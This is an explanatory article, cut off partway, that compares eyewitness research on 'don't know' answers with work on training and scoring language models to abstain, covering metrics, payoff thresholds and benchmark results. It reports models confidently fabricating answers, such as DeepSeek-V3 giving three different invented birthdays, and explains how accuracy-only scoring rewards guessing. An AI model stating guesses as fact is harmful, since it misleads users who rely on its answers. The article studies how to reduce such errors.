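# Teaching Language Models to Say They Don't Know: Evidence from Eyewitness Interviewing and Abstention Training

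## What a don't-know answer is and how to score it

A don't-know answer is a reply that gives no substantive answer because the speaker does not know or remember. Psychologists who study police interviews care about these replies because witnesses often answer questions they have no basis for answering. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have the same problem and can confidently give a name or date they never learned. A fabrication is a wrong answer that a person or model states as fact without intending to deceive. Machine-learning researchers mostly call this a "hallucination", and they call a model's don't-know answer an "abstention".

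Scoboria, Memon and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Responding to Questioning Using a Brief Retrieval Training*, showed undergraduates a five-minute film of a burglary and a police chase, and 25 minutes later asked them about it. One question was where the robbers said they were going after the robbery, though the robbers never say. A witness can point that out, say she doesn't know, or name a place. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that children and adults often give a substantive answer to a question like this if the question sounds plausible.

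In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to give the date only if it knew. The model was free not to answer, but it made up a different date on each of three attempts: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

### Questions with and without an answer

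The two cases differ slightly, because nothing in the film could tell the witness where the robbers were going, whereas Kalai has a birthday that some other respondent could know. Interview researchers call a question unanswerable when it concerns something that was not in the event or, more generally, when the respondent could not have known the answer. "What did the robber's vest say on the back?" is answerable because the film shows the vest. Whether the birthday question is answerable for a given model depends on the text it learned from, which outsiders usually can't check. Machine-learning researchers therefore tend to count a question as answerable if it has a verifiable answer at all.

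Real interviewers rarely know what happened, so they cannot sort their questions in advance. Experimenters can, because they chose the film. Scoboria and colleagues asked ten questions of each type and coded the replies into six outcomes:

| Question | Right | Wrong | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answerable | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Don't know |
| Unanswerable | Question rejected ("that was not there") | Any substantive answer | Don't know |

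A rejection is more useful to an investigator than a don't-know answer because it indicates that something was absent. But adults say "don't know" to unanswerable questions more often than they reject them. Scoboria and colleagues interpret this as underreporting. In their view, people know that the detail was missing but find it more socially acceptable to say "I don't know" than to say "that was not there" repeatedly.

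A don't-know answer is weak evidence that the person has nothing in memory, because people also give it for other reasons. A guide from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, gives examples such as fearing a second mistake after getting an earlier answer wrong, or not wanting to contradict what the interviewer has implied. Fisico (2009), in *The effects of interviewer instructions and interviewee motivation*, had people clarify their don't-know answers and could then recode a significant proportion of them as correct or incorrect. Recoding raised accuracy for unanswerable questions and lowered it for answerable ones. This is roughly what one would expect if some of the replies had meant "that was not there" and others had come from people with shaky memories that were better left unreported.

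Research on models usually uses a coarser table. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has five outcomes because, for questions a model should decline, it distinguishes only between declining and answering. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) uses multiple-choice questions with a single option for both "I don't know" and "none of the above". Neither scheme can distinguish recognizing a question's false premise from merely being unsure. *Know Your Limits* also counts refusals of harmful requests as abstention, although refusing such a request is different from not knowing the answer.

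### Quantity and accuracy

A forced-report test requires the respondent to answer every question, even if she has to guess, while a free-report test lets her leave any question unanswered. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) argued in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* that free report requires two measures, and illustrated them with a witness who correctly names three of the five people present at an event. Her quantity, the correct answers as a share of everything asked for, is 60%. Her accuracy, the correct answers as a share of the answers she gave, is 100%. If she then adds a fourth name and that person wasn't there, her accuracy drops to 75% while her quantity stays at 60%.

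In symbols, let *N* be the number of questions, *A* the number that receive a substantive answer, and *C* the number answered correctly. Then

- quantity = *C* / *N*
- accuracy = *C* / *A*
- coverage = *A* / *N*

and quantity is accuracy multiplied by coverage. Interview researchers call coverage "output", though Scoboria and colleagues include rejections of unanswerable questions in it. Forced report makes *A* equal to *N*, so quantity and accuracy become the same number. An experimenter who forces every answer cannot find out how well a person would have screened her own replies.

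Under free report, both accuracy and quantity can mislead. A respondent who correctly answers one easy question and declines the other ninety-nine has an accuracy of 100%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a model that refuses everything makes no mistakes but is useless. Wrong answers don't lower quantity, so guessing at every question never reduces a respondent's quantity score and will sometimes raise it.

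We would like to know how many correct answers a person lost by trying to avoid wrong ones, meaning answers she withheld but would have got right under forced report. *The Strategic Regulation of Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith and Koriat, 1999) describes an experiment that gives an idea of the numbers. Participants answered 60 general-knowledge questions, either by producing a word (recall) or by choosing among five options (recognition), under either forced or free report. A wrong answer lost them as much as a correct one earned.

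When people had to answer every recall question (forced report), they got 47.6% right. When they could decline to answer (free report), they got 47.8% of all questions right (quantity), and 76.6% of the answers they gave were correct (accuracy), which implies that they answered about 62% of the questions. Wrong answers fell from 52% of all questions to about 15%, with no loss of correct answers. In recognition, free report had an accuracy of 76.9%, and wrong answers fell from 33% of all questions to about 18%, but correct answers also fell, from 67.0% to 61.5%.

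That 5.5-point drop in correct answers probably overstates the loss of knowledge. Participants in the recognition test left about a fifth of the questions blank, and blind guessing among five options would have got a fifth of those right, which accounts for 4 of the 5.5 points. Most of the lost correct answers may therefore have been lucky guesses, which are of little use to an investigator. In the recall test, where a blind guess is almost never right, there was no such loss. The question format therefore affects how many correct answers people seem to lose by not answering, independently of how well they judge their own memories.

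Comparing averages under free and forced report yields only a net figure. In *I-CALM*, a paper on prompting that borrows from Koriat and Goldsmith's work, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) count the correct answers lost to abstention, question by question. The model first answers or abstains, and after every abstention the researchers require a best guess. If the guess is right, they count a correct answer as lost. The guess is a new output, though, so it may not match what the model would have said had it answered straight away. This is still the most direct count available, and few studies of models include anything like it.

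### The same measures under other names

Machine-learning researchers use all of these measures, but "accuracy" has two meanings. On most leaderboards it is the share of all questions a model gets right, which Koriat and Goldsmith call "quantity".

| Measure | What it divides | Common names in machine learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity | Correct answers by all questions | Accuracy, overall correct, pass rate |
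| Accuracy | Correct answers by answers given | Correct given attempted, reliable accuracy, selective accuracy, precision |
| Coverage | Answers given by all questions | Coverage, attempt rate, acceptance rate |
| Lost correct answers | Withheld answers that would have been right, by all that would have been right | One minus "correct answer retention" |

"Overall correct" and "correct given attempted" come from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each reply is graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply that names the wrong footballer counts as incorrect even if it adds "I am not totally sure", while one that only tells the user to look it up online counts as not attempted. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revision of the set, kept this grading scheme.

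OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, and which one scores better depends on the measure. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that ranks models by the share of all questions they get right would put o4-mini ahead by two points. Among only the questions each model answered, the newer model was right 46% of the time and o4-mini 24%. The two models may know different things, so the two-point gap does not measure how many correct answers were lost to abstention.

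Several groups have tried to summarize performance in a single score. Wei and colleagues take the harmonic mean of quantity and accuracy. A model that answers every question and gets 30% right scores about the same (30%) as one that is right in 80% of its attempts but answers only 19% of all questions correctly, even though the first gives wrong answers in 70% of its attempts and the second in 20%. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 expert-level questions, subtract the number of wrong answers from the number of correct ones and divide by the number of questions. A model that always declined would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

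Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, explain why no such score can show which model abstains better. Any single score has to assign a value to an abstention. Leaderboard accuracy counts it as a wrong answer, the share of wrong answers among all questions counts it as a correct one, and the difference between the two puts it halfway between right and wrong. A model's score can therefore rise or fall when it abstains more, even if it picks the questions at random. They imagine one model that answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers and the second far more correct ones, but neither fact shows which is better at telling its good answers from its bad ones, because the second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident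 5%.

Their remedy is to compare models at the same coverage. The idea of tracking coverage together with risk (the error rate among answers given) is older than language models. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to classify, and to El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 formal treatment.

Papers also define "hallucination rate" differently. Zhang and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions. Jackson and colleagues divide them by all replies that were not fully correct, including abstentions, which gives much higher figures. For o4-mini's SimpleQA results, the rate is 99% instead of 75%. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the October update of that test, a different model led on each measure. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest quantity, at 68%, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination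 rate, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, at 54.

### How a language model is made

Developers build a language model in stages, and they can try to influence abstention at more than one stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. This works well for patterns such as spelling, but badly for arbitrary facts that the text rarely mentions. OpenAI also notes that the statements in the text aren't labeled as true or false. The resulting model continues text fluently whether or not it has learned the relevant fact.

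Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples, typically questions paired with the replies that developers want. To teach abstention, researchers can find the questions a model gets wrong and replace the answers in the examples with "I don't know". In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule assigns each a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. One rule gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Both methods change the model itself, whereas a prompt, the text a user or developer gives the model during use, changes only its input. Telling a model in the prompt to answer only if it is sure is therefore the closest equivalent to an interviewer telling a witness that she may say "I don't know".

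Such permission or training may remove right answers as well as wrong ones. The recall experiment shows that people can sometimes drop most of their errors and keep what they know. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested a simple safeguard by having four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. All four gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones.

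## How people decide whether to answer

People who say "I don't know" may well have an answer in mind but have decided not to give it. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) split that decision into steps, predicted how each step would affect accuracy and quantity, and tested the predictions on students at the University of Haifa.

### The steps

A person who is asked a question searches her memory for a best candidate, the most likely answer she can come up with, which may be only a wild guess. She then estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the candidate is correct. This step is called monitoring. In the next step, control, she compares that probability with her response criterion, the lowest confidence at which she is willing to answer. If the probability reaches the criterion, she reports the candidate. Otherwise, she says "I don't know" or leaves the question blank.

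Suppose a detective asks a witness which street the car turned into, and the witness is 60% confident that it was Mill Road. If the detective only wants leads, the witness may set her criterion for answering at 30% and say "Mill Road". In court, she may set it at 90% and say she doesn't remember. Her memory and her judgment of it are equally good on both occasions.

The model doesn't explain how memory search works or where confidence comes from. It also covers only the choice between answering and not answering, although people can give a vaguer answer instead. It assumes that people can't retrieve more just by wanting to. Koriat and Goldsmith cite earlier experiments in which paying people for correct answers made little or no difference to how many they produced. If so, a person can raise her accuracy only by leaving out answers, some of which may have been correct.

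Performance under free report then depends on four things:

- retention: how many correct candidates the search produces
- monitoring: how well confidence separates correct candidates from wrong ones
- control sensitivity: how closely decisions to answer follow confidence
- the response criterion: how much confidence the person requires

Two people can get the same poor score for different reasons. *The Role of Metacognitive Processes in the Regulation of Memory Performance* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1998) describes a teacher who finds a correct answer crossed out on a student's exam. The student retrieved the answer but then misjudged it, and it isn't obvious whether an exam should penalize that.

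### Choosing a criterion

How strict should the criterion be? Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points, and no answer scores zero. If the candidate has probability *p* of being correct, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)λ

points. This is more than zero, and so better than silence, when

*p* > λ / (1 + λ).

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one (λ = 1), the person should answer whenever she is more than 50% sure. If the penalty is ten times the reward (λ = 10), she should answer only if she is at least 91% sure. If there is no penalty, she should always guess.

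The formula uses the actual probability of being correct, but a person must rely on her confidence. An overconfident person will answer too often even if she applies the right threshold. Witnesses also aren't given the payoffs, so they have to infer from the situation how much a mistake would matter.

### What a stricter criterion costs

To see the effects of different criteria, Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a person whose answers are spread evenly over eleven confidence levels, from 0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Her confidence matches her accuracy at every level, so exactly 30% of the answers she holds with a confidence of 0.3 are correct. If she faces 110 questions, ten at each level, she has three correct answers and seven wrong ones at 0.3, eight correct and two wrong at 0.8, and 55 of each over the whole test.

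| Criterion | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy | Quantity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (forced report) | 55 | 55 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 45 | 55% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 15 | 75% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 | 95% | 17% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 9% |

Moving from forced report to a criterion of 0.5 removes 10 of her correct answers and 40 wrong ones. Moving from 0.5 to 0.9 removes another 26 correct answers but only 14 wrong ones. This happens because a stricter criterion always discards the least trusted of the remaining answers. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 discards the ten answers at 0.1, one of which is correct, while raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 discards the ten at 0.9, nine of which are correct. Both changes raise accuracy by five percentage points.

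The table also matches the payoff formula. With equal stakes, a criterion of 0.5 earns her 30 points, and no other criterion earns more. With a tenfold penalty, the same criterion loses her 105 points, and she does best by giving only the answers she is certain of. Her answers at 0.9 confidence lose her one point overall because 0.9 is just below the 0.91 threshold.

There would be no trade-off if she could tell perfectly which of her answers were correct. She would give 55 answers a confidence of 1.0 and the other 55 a confidence of 0. Any criterion above zero would remove every wrong answer and keep every correct one, for an accuracy of 100% and a quantity of 50%. If her confidence were instead unrelated to correctness, half the answers at each level would be right. A criterion of 0.5 would then discard 25 correct answers along with 25 wrong ones, leaving her accuracy at 50% and reducing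 her quantity to 27%.

### Resolution and calibration

These cases differ in resolution, meaning how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Resolution is easy to confuse with calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers.

A person can have good calibration without good resolution, and vice versa. Someone who gets half her answers right and says "50%" every time has perfect calibration and no resolution. She cannot use her confidence to decide which answers to withhold, because it is the same for all of them. Someone who gives 41% to every correct answer and 40% to every wrong one has very poor calibration but perfect resolution. With a criterion of 41%, she would give all her correct answers and withhold all her wrong ones.

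Koriat and Goldsmith therefore treat resolution as the critical quality, since it limits what any criterion can achieve. Calibration still matters for putting the criterion in the right place. With equal stakes, the payoff formula sets the criterion at 50%, so the person who says 40% and 41% would withhold every answer. If she learned how often she was right at each number, she could fix this by moving her criterion. Moving it would not help the person who always says "50%", because every answer would still fall on the same side of it.

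### How well students screen their own answers

The first experiment of 1996 involved 71 students and 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. Some students took a recall test and others took a recognition test with five options per question. Everyone first took the test under forced report and rated their confidence in each answer. They then retook it under free report, for money. One group gained a shekel for each correct answer and lost a shekel for each wrong one, while another group lost ten shekels for each wrong one.

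In this two-phase design, the forced answers show what each person could retrieve, the confidence ratings show how they monitored the accuracy of those answers, and the second test shows which answers they chose to report. Only about 1% of answers changed between the phases, so people almost always either kept or dropped their original answers on the second test.

| Test | Forced report, correct | Equal penalty, accuracy | Equal penalty, quantity | Tenfold penalty, accuracy | Tenfold penalty, quantity |
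| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 46.7% | 76.4% | 38.0% | 88.1% | 38.5% |
| Recognition | 63.5% | 84.4% | 47.3% | 91.1% | 43.6% |

Out of 60 recall questions, the students facing an equal penalty gave up about 5 correct answers and avoided about 25 wrong ones. In recognition, they gave up about 10 and avoided about 17. The estimates of correct answers lost are probably a little too high, because the forced-report figures pool both payment groups and the equal-penalty group had got slightly fewer questions right to begin with. About 5 of the correct recognition answers they gave up were probably lucky guesses, by the reasoning in the previous section.

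After adjusting for the difference between the groups and averaging over both kinds of test, Koriat and Goldsmith found that the tenfold penalty raised accuracy from 81.4% to 88.7% and lowered quantity from 44.6% to 39.1%. In the unadjusted recall results, the penalty seems to have raised accuracy without lowering quantity, but this too comes from the difference between the groups.

They measured resolution with a statistic called gamma, which is calculated from every pair of one correct and one wrong answer by the same person, excluding pairs with equal confidence. Gamma is the share of pairs in which the person was more confident in the correct answer, minus the share in which they were more confident in the wrong one. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Gamma averaged 0.87 in recall, so people were more confident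 in the correct answer in about 93% of these pairs. In recognition it averaged 0.68, or 84% of pairs. Confidence is probably a better guide in recall because often nothing plausible comes to mind, whereas a list of options always includes something that might be right.

The same statistic, calculated between confidence and the decision to answer, was 0.97 in recall and 0.93 in recognition, so people almost always followed their confidence. They relied on it more than was warranted, presumably because they had nothing better to go on. The link doesn't seem to depend on cash prizes for accuracy or on one kind of audience. *Conversational pragmatics* (2023) compared memory reports in four social contexts and found a correlation between confidence and the decision to report of 0.80 to 0.82 in each.

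For each student, Koriat and Goldsmith looked for the confidence cut-off that best separated the answers the student gave from those the student withheld. These cut-offs accounted for 92% of all decisions. They averaged 0.61 with the equal penalty, where the formula gives 0.50, and 0.84 with the tenfold penalty, where it gives 0.91. Students facing the larger penalty therefore set a higher cut-off, but the difference between the groups was smaller than the formula implies. The estimates are upper bounds, because someone who only ever reports 50% or 70% confidence could have a cut-off anywhere in between. The equal-penalty group may thus have been closer to the formula's value than it appears, and the tenfold-penalty group further from it.

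### When the loss is small and when it is large

In the 1994 recall experiment described in the previous section, free report did not reduce the number of correct answers, although the questions and payoffs were the same as in 1996. The 1994 students answered more of the recall questions, 63% compared with about 50% in 1996. Koriat and Goldsmith suggest that people become choosier after a round in which they had to answer everything. Their second experiment, which varied the order of the two rounds, gives this some support. The average criterion was 0.75 when forced report came first and 0.56 when it came second, though the difference was reliable for only one set of questions.

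Goldsmith and Koriat recount another of the 1994 experiments, in which a single wrong answer lost a student all her winnings. Accuracy rose to 90.1% in recall and 92.7% in recognition, and a quarter of the students made no mistakes. But the students overall answered only 40% of the recall questions and 50% of the recognition questions.

Together, the 1994 experiments match the simulation well. Averaged over recall and recognition, letting people skip questions at equal stakes raised accuracy by 19 points and lowered quantity by 3, a drop too small to be statistically reliable. The threat of losing everything then raised accuracy by another 15 points but lowered quantity by 13. The first few answers people drop are mostly wrong, but an interviewer who pushes for near-certainty should expect to lose many more correct answers.

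These experiments also cleared up a disagreement between two fields. Eyewitness researchers advise interviewers to let witnesses tell the story in their own words and to put less trust in answers to specific questions. Laboratory researchers had found for decades that people give more correct answers when they choose from a list than when they have to recall. The eyewitness researchers were measuring accuracy, while the laboratory researchers were measuring quantity. Studies in both fields also usually let people leave things out in recall but not in recognition. When Koriat and Goldsmith let people skip questions in both kinds of test, accuracy was practically the same. At least for these materials, recall had seemed more accurate because people were free not to answer.

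Investigators don't always want witnesses to have that freedom. Early in a case, an investigator may need every possible lead, including some that turn out to be wrong. Koriat and Goldsmith note that it may then be better to stop witnesses from screening their memories, because a witness with imperfect monitoring could screen out the one detail that matters.

### Questions that fool people

If permission works through monitoring, it should do little good on questions where monitoring fails. The second 1996 experiment tested this with 30 students and 90 recall questions. Thirty questions were deceptive, meaning that they bring to mind a wrong answer that feels right. Many people asked for the capital of Australia confidently say Sydney, and many asked who composed the "Unfinished Symphony" say Mozart or Beethoven rather than Schubert. Another thirty questions were standard, and the last thirty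 were so hard that people rarely thought of any answer. The penalty for a wrong answer equaled the reward for a correct one.

| Questions | Forced report, correct | Free report, accuracy | Free report, quantity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 27.9% | 75.0% | 22.3% |
| Deceptive | 11.8% | 21.0% | 7.6% |

Letting people skip questions nearly tripled their accuracy on the standard questions, but four out of five answers to the deceptive ones were still wrong. People needed 50% accuracy to break even, so answering the deceptive questions lost them money.

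The students' estimated criterion was about the same for both sets, 0.68 for the standard questions and 0.63 for the deceptive ones, and in both cases their decisions closely followed their confidence. The problem with the deceptive questions was the confidence itself, which averaged 32% when only 12% of answers were correct. Gamma was 0.26, compared with 0.90 for the standard questions.

The deceptive questions were also harder than the standard ones, so Koriat and Goldsmith made a comparably hard set by mixing 12 of the standard questions with 18 very hard ones. Under forced report, people answered 11.2% of this set correctly, almost exactly the same as for the deceptive questions. Under free report, accuracy on the set rose to 63.0%, with a quantity of 8.6%. People knew as little about these questions as about the deceptive ones, but on these they could tell that they didn't know.

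The results for the deceptive questions look better when measured by the number of wrong answers. The averages imply that people answered about 36% of these questions, which reduced wrong answers from 88% of the questions to about 29%. But people also lost over a third of their few correct answers, and an investigator would still have had little reason to believe the answers they gave. On the standard questions, people dropped about 90% of their wrong answers and 20% of their correct ones.

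An interviewer who tells a witness that she may say "I don't know" is relying on her to notice when she doesn't know. Some things that happen to witnesses damage this ability. Koriat and Goldsmith cite an experiment in which people who had received misleading information after an event reported with high confidence that there had been three perpetrators, when there had been two. In another, by Kelley and Lindsay, people saw possible answers to general-knowledge questions beforehand. Those answers then came to mind more easily, which made people more confident in them, whether they were right or wrong. A witness in either position would probably not say "I don't know", because she would think she knew.

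A single free-report score can hide such problems because it depends on the criterion the person chose. Koriat and Goldsmith recommend using a person's forced answers and confidence ratings to calculate what that person's accuracy and quantity would have been at every criterion. They call the resulting pair of curves a quantity-accuracy profile. Two of their students had nearly equal forced-report scores, but one had much better monitoring and could have reached a far higher accuracy. Another student knew a great deal and could have been perfectly accurate by skipping just a few questions, but was underconfident and withheld many correct answers under the tenfold penalty. Researchers also need forced answers with confidence ratings to run the same analysis on language models.

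### Higham's alternative

Signal detection theory is an older way of analysing decisions based on uncertain evidence. In a typical memory task, a person says whether a word was on a list she saw earlier. Her evidence is how familiar the word feels. Old words feel more familiar than new ones on average, but the two ranges overlap. The theory gives one number for how far apart the ranges are and another for how much familiarity she requires before she says "old". Koriat and Goldsmith argued in 1996 that this standard version doesn't suit free report, because it can't separate how much a person remembers from how well she monitors her memory.

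Higham (2007), in *No Special K!*, responded with type-2 signal detection, in which a person has to detect whether her own answer is correct. Reporting a correct candidate answer is a hit, and reporting a wrong one is a false alarm. The averages for the standard questions above imply a hit rate of about 80% and a false-alarm rate of about 10%. For the deceptive questions, the rates are about 64% and 32%.

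Higham's participants answered questions from the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), an American college entrance exam. Some lost a quarter of a point for each wrong answer and others lost four points. Higham also collected a best guess for every question they left blank. The payoff formula gives criteria of 0.20 and 0.80 for those penalties. A blind guess among five options also has a 0.20 chance of being correct, so exams use the quarter-point penalty to make blind guessing worth zero points on average.

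That scoring rule assumes that a student either knows the answer or guesses blindly. In a second experiment, Higham also asked for confidence ratings and plotted how hits and false alarms rise together as the criterion loosens. The plot didn't fit this assumption, but it did fit a model in which the evidence for correct answers and for wrong answers forms two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Under this model, a person withholds some correct answers and reports some wrong ones wherever she sets the criterion, and only a greater distance between the bell curves can reduce both errors.

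Goldsmith (2011), in *Quantity-Accuracy Profiles or Type-2 Signal Detection Measures?*, accepts much of this. Both methods use forced and free report, both take the forced score as the measure of memory, and either can use the other's measure of resolution. His main objection concerns overconfident people. Suppose misleading information makes a witness surer of all her answers, so she reports more of them. Signal detection measures would normally show a looser criterion, even though she still requires as much confidence as before. Koriat and Goldsmith's estimate avoids that mistake because it uses the confidence she states. But as Higham pointed out, if she only starts to use the confidence ratings differently, the estimate will show a change in her criterion when there was none.

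Higham and Goldsmith disagree about how to interpret one of Higham's results. Higham gave some participants feedback on whether their answers were correct, and on Koriat and Goldsmith's measure these people seemed to adopt a looser criterion. Higham thinks they only changed how they turned a feeling of confidence into a number. Goldsmith thinks the feedback made them less confident, and that they then lowered their standard to avoid leaving too many questions blank. Goldsmith's explanation seems more natural, because it is hard to see why feedback would change people's numbers but not their feelings. But he concedes that the data needed to check it, such as average confidence, aren't available.

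The choice of method doesn't affect the count of correct answers withheld, because that count comes directly from the forced and free answers. It does matter for explaining why a person answers too much. An overconfident witness and a witness who doesn't mind being wrong may give equally many wrong answers, but asking them to be careful is only likely to help the second.

### Older adults

In *Memory accuracy in old age*, Pansky, Goldsmith and colleagues (2009) used the two-phase design to find out why older people's memory reports are less accurate. They showed participants a four-minute slide show about a family whose cat climbs an electricity pole, then asked 30 questions with five options each. The participants were 20 people aged 62 to 87 and two groups of 20 young adults, one of which had to count tones while watching. This lowered the distracted group's memory to the level of the older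 group, so any remaining difference between those two groups would have to come from something other than how much they remembered. Participants gained as much for a correct answer as they lost for a wrong one.

| Group | Forced report, correct | Free report, accuracy | Confidence and correctness (gamma) | Confidence and answering (gamma) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young | 84% | 98% | 0.92 | 0.99 |
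| Young, distracted | 68% | 94% | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Older | 69% | 87% | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The older adults monitored their memory less well than the undistracted young adults, but no worse than the distracted ones. Poor monitoring seems to have come from taking in less of the story. Earlier experiments by Kelley and Sahakyan, which Pansky and colleagues review, also suggest this, because young adults who had studied word pairs while distracted monitored their memory about as poorly as older adults did.

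The groups also differed in control. The older group answered 19.7 of the 30 questions on average and the distracted young group 15.9, though both groups knew about as much and were about equally confident. This suggests that the older group used a looser criterion for answering. Pansky and colleagues suggest that older people may want to save face by giving a reasonable number of answers, whereas the distracted young adults could blame the tones for the questions they skipped. The older group's decisions also followed their confidence less closely, especially among people who kept repeating the same mistakes on a card-sorting test, a common sign of weaker executive control.

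The evidence on control is weaker than the evidence on monitoring. The groups were small, and a further analysis comparing older adults with undistracted young adults found no direct effect of age on how many answers people withheld. Two earlier word-list studies also found no age difference in control. Pansky and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out that older people's confidence changed between the two rounds, which might explain the looser link between confidence and answering.

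Even if the older adults did use a looser criterion, it didn't lower their scores here. They earned 143 points on average and the distracted young adults 138.5, a difference well within chance. At ten points gained or lost per answer, these totals imply that the older group gave about 17.0 correct and 2.7 wrong answers, and the distracted group about 14.9 and 1.0. The older adults' extra answers were thus right slightly more often than wrong, which is about the point where people should stop answering under the payoff formula when the stakes are equal. Using the same criterion would be a problem in a criminal trial, where a wrong answer may do far more harm than a missing one.

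## Adult witnesses who are told they may say "don't know"

An interviewer can't pay witnesses for accuracy, but she can tell them before she starts that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. In most experiments on this instruction, researchers ask students answerable and unanswerable questions about a short film of a crime. They vary what the interviewer says beforehand and compare the numbers of right and wrong answers.

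### Encouraging and discouraging don't-know answers

For her master's thesis, Fisico varied both people's motivation to be accurate and whether the interviewer's instructions encouraged or discouraged don't-know answers. The instructions changed how often people said "don't know", but their effect on accuracy for answerable questions depended on motivation. This makes it harder to generalize from any of these experiments, because a student who takes part for course credit may not care much about getting a detail right, while a witness may care a great deal about that or about pleasing the police.

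*Encouraging Interviewees To Say "I Don't Know" Improves Performance* (business.mega.mu, 2013) summarizes two experiments on the instruction that Fisico and her supervisor, Alan Scoboria, published that year. In one, 78 undergraduates watched the burglary film described earlier, recalled what they could, spent 20 minutes on logic problems, and then answered 24 questions. The interviewer encouraged some of them to say "I don't know" whenever they were unsure, told others to avoid saying it unless absolutely necessary, and gave the rest no instruction about it. The other experiment used 76 new students and a delay of seven days instead of 25 minutes.

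The encouraged students gave fewer wrong answers than the others and about as many correct ones. The results after seven days were similar. Students who heard nothing about don't-know answers did not differ reliably from those who had to avoid them. An interviewer who never mentions the option may get much the same answers as one who discourages it.

The finding on correct answers would be more convincing if the groups had been larger than about 26 people each. Judging by how much scores varied in later experiments with the same film, a study of this size would miss a real loss of one correct answer per person, out of perhaps five, about four times in ten. Neither experiment found a loss, so one of that size is less likely, but they could easily have missed a smaller one.

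Whenever an encouraged student said "I don't know", the interviewer asked whether the student couldn't remember the detail or the film hadn't shown it. After hearing this a few times, students probably realized that some questions had no answer, and some of the benefit may have come from that hint.

### What witnesses mean by "don't know"

The follow-up question deals with an ambiguity that earlier research had found. In *"Don't know" responding to answerable and unanswerable questions*, Scoboria, Mazzoni and Kirsch (2008) showed people a video and then questioned them, some under hypnosis. Some of the questions were phrased misleadingly. They also asked people what they had meant by their don't-know answers. A third of these answers meant that the detail had not been in the video. Recoding them that way lowered accuracy on answerable questions, especially for hypnotized people.

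For example, suppose a witness responds to ten answerable questions with five correct answers, two wrong ones and three don't-knows. Her accuracy, excluding don't-knows, is 5 out of 7, or 71%. If one of the don't-knows meant "that was not there", she was wrong, because the detail was there, and her accuracy falls to 5 out of 8, or 63%. Now suppose she responds to ten unanswerable questions with four rejections, three made-up answers and three don't-knows. Her accuracy is 4 out of 7, or 57%. If one of these don't-knows meant "that was not there", she was right, and her accuracy rises to 5 out of 8, or 63%.

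Fisico's thesis also found that recoding lowered accuracy on answerable questions and raised it on unanswerable ones. Output increased too, because each recoded reply counts as an answer. Studies that treat every don't-know as a withheld answer therefore somewhat overstate people's accuracy on answerable questions and understate it on unanswerable ones.

In the example, the interviewer's follow-ups would produce one true and one false report that something was absent, and she couldn't tell which was which. The follow-up is only useful if the true reports outnumber the false ones. This seems to have happened in the 2013 experiments, since business.mega.mu reports that accuracy rose when people explained their don't-know answers. But these experiments deliberately included many unanswerable questions. An interviewer who mostly asks about things the witness has already mentioned will ask fewer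 unanswerable questions, so a larger share of the "that was not there" replies she gets will be wrong.

Real witnesses may also say "I don't know" because they would rather not tell. Hope, who wrote the CREST guide on such answers, mentions people who want to protect someone close to them and people who fear the interviewer will use the information against them. Her advice is mostly to build trust and explain how investigators will keep the information safe. Students who have just watched a film have nothing to hide, so experiments with them can't show whether permission to say "I don't know" also makes it easier for reluctant witnesses to withhold what they know.

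### Training compared with a warning

Adults still make up many answers when they are only told that they may say "don't know". When Scoboria and colleagues tested a short memory training in 2013, they told all participants, including the control groups, that "don't know" was an acceptable answer. The control groups still made up answers to about three of the ten unanswerable questions.

The training took two to four minutes. The interviewer taught people to ask themselves whether they could fully answer the question from the information they had, what that information was, where it came from, how certain they were of each piece, and what their best answer was. People practiced on two easy questions and kept the list on a card. Asking where the information came from was meant to catch details they had picked up elsewhere or had only expected to see in a burglary.

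Half of the 54 students received the training. In a separate experiment with 50 students, the interviewer instead gave half of them a one-sentence warning that some questions might not have an answer. The table shows the average number of replies of each kind, out of ten questions of each type.

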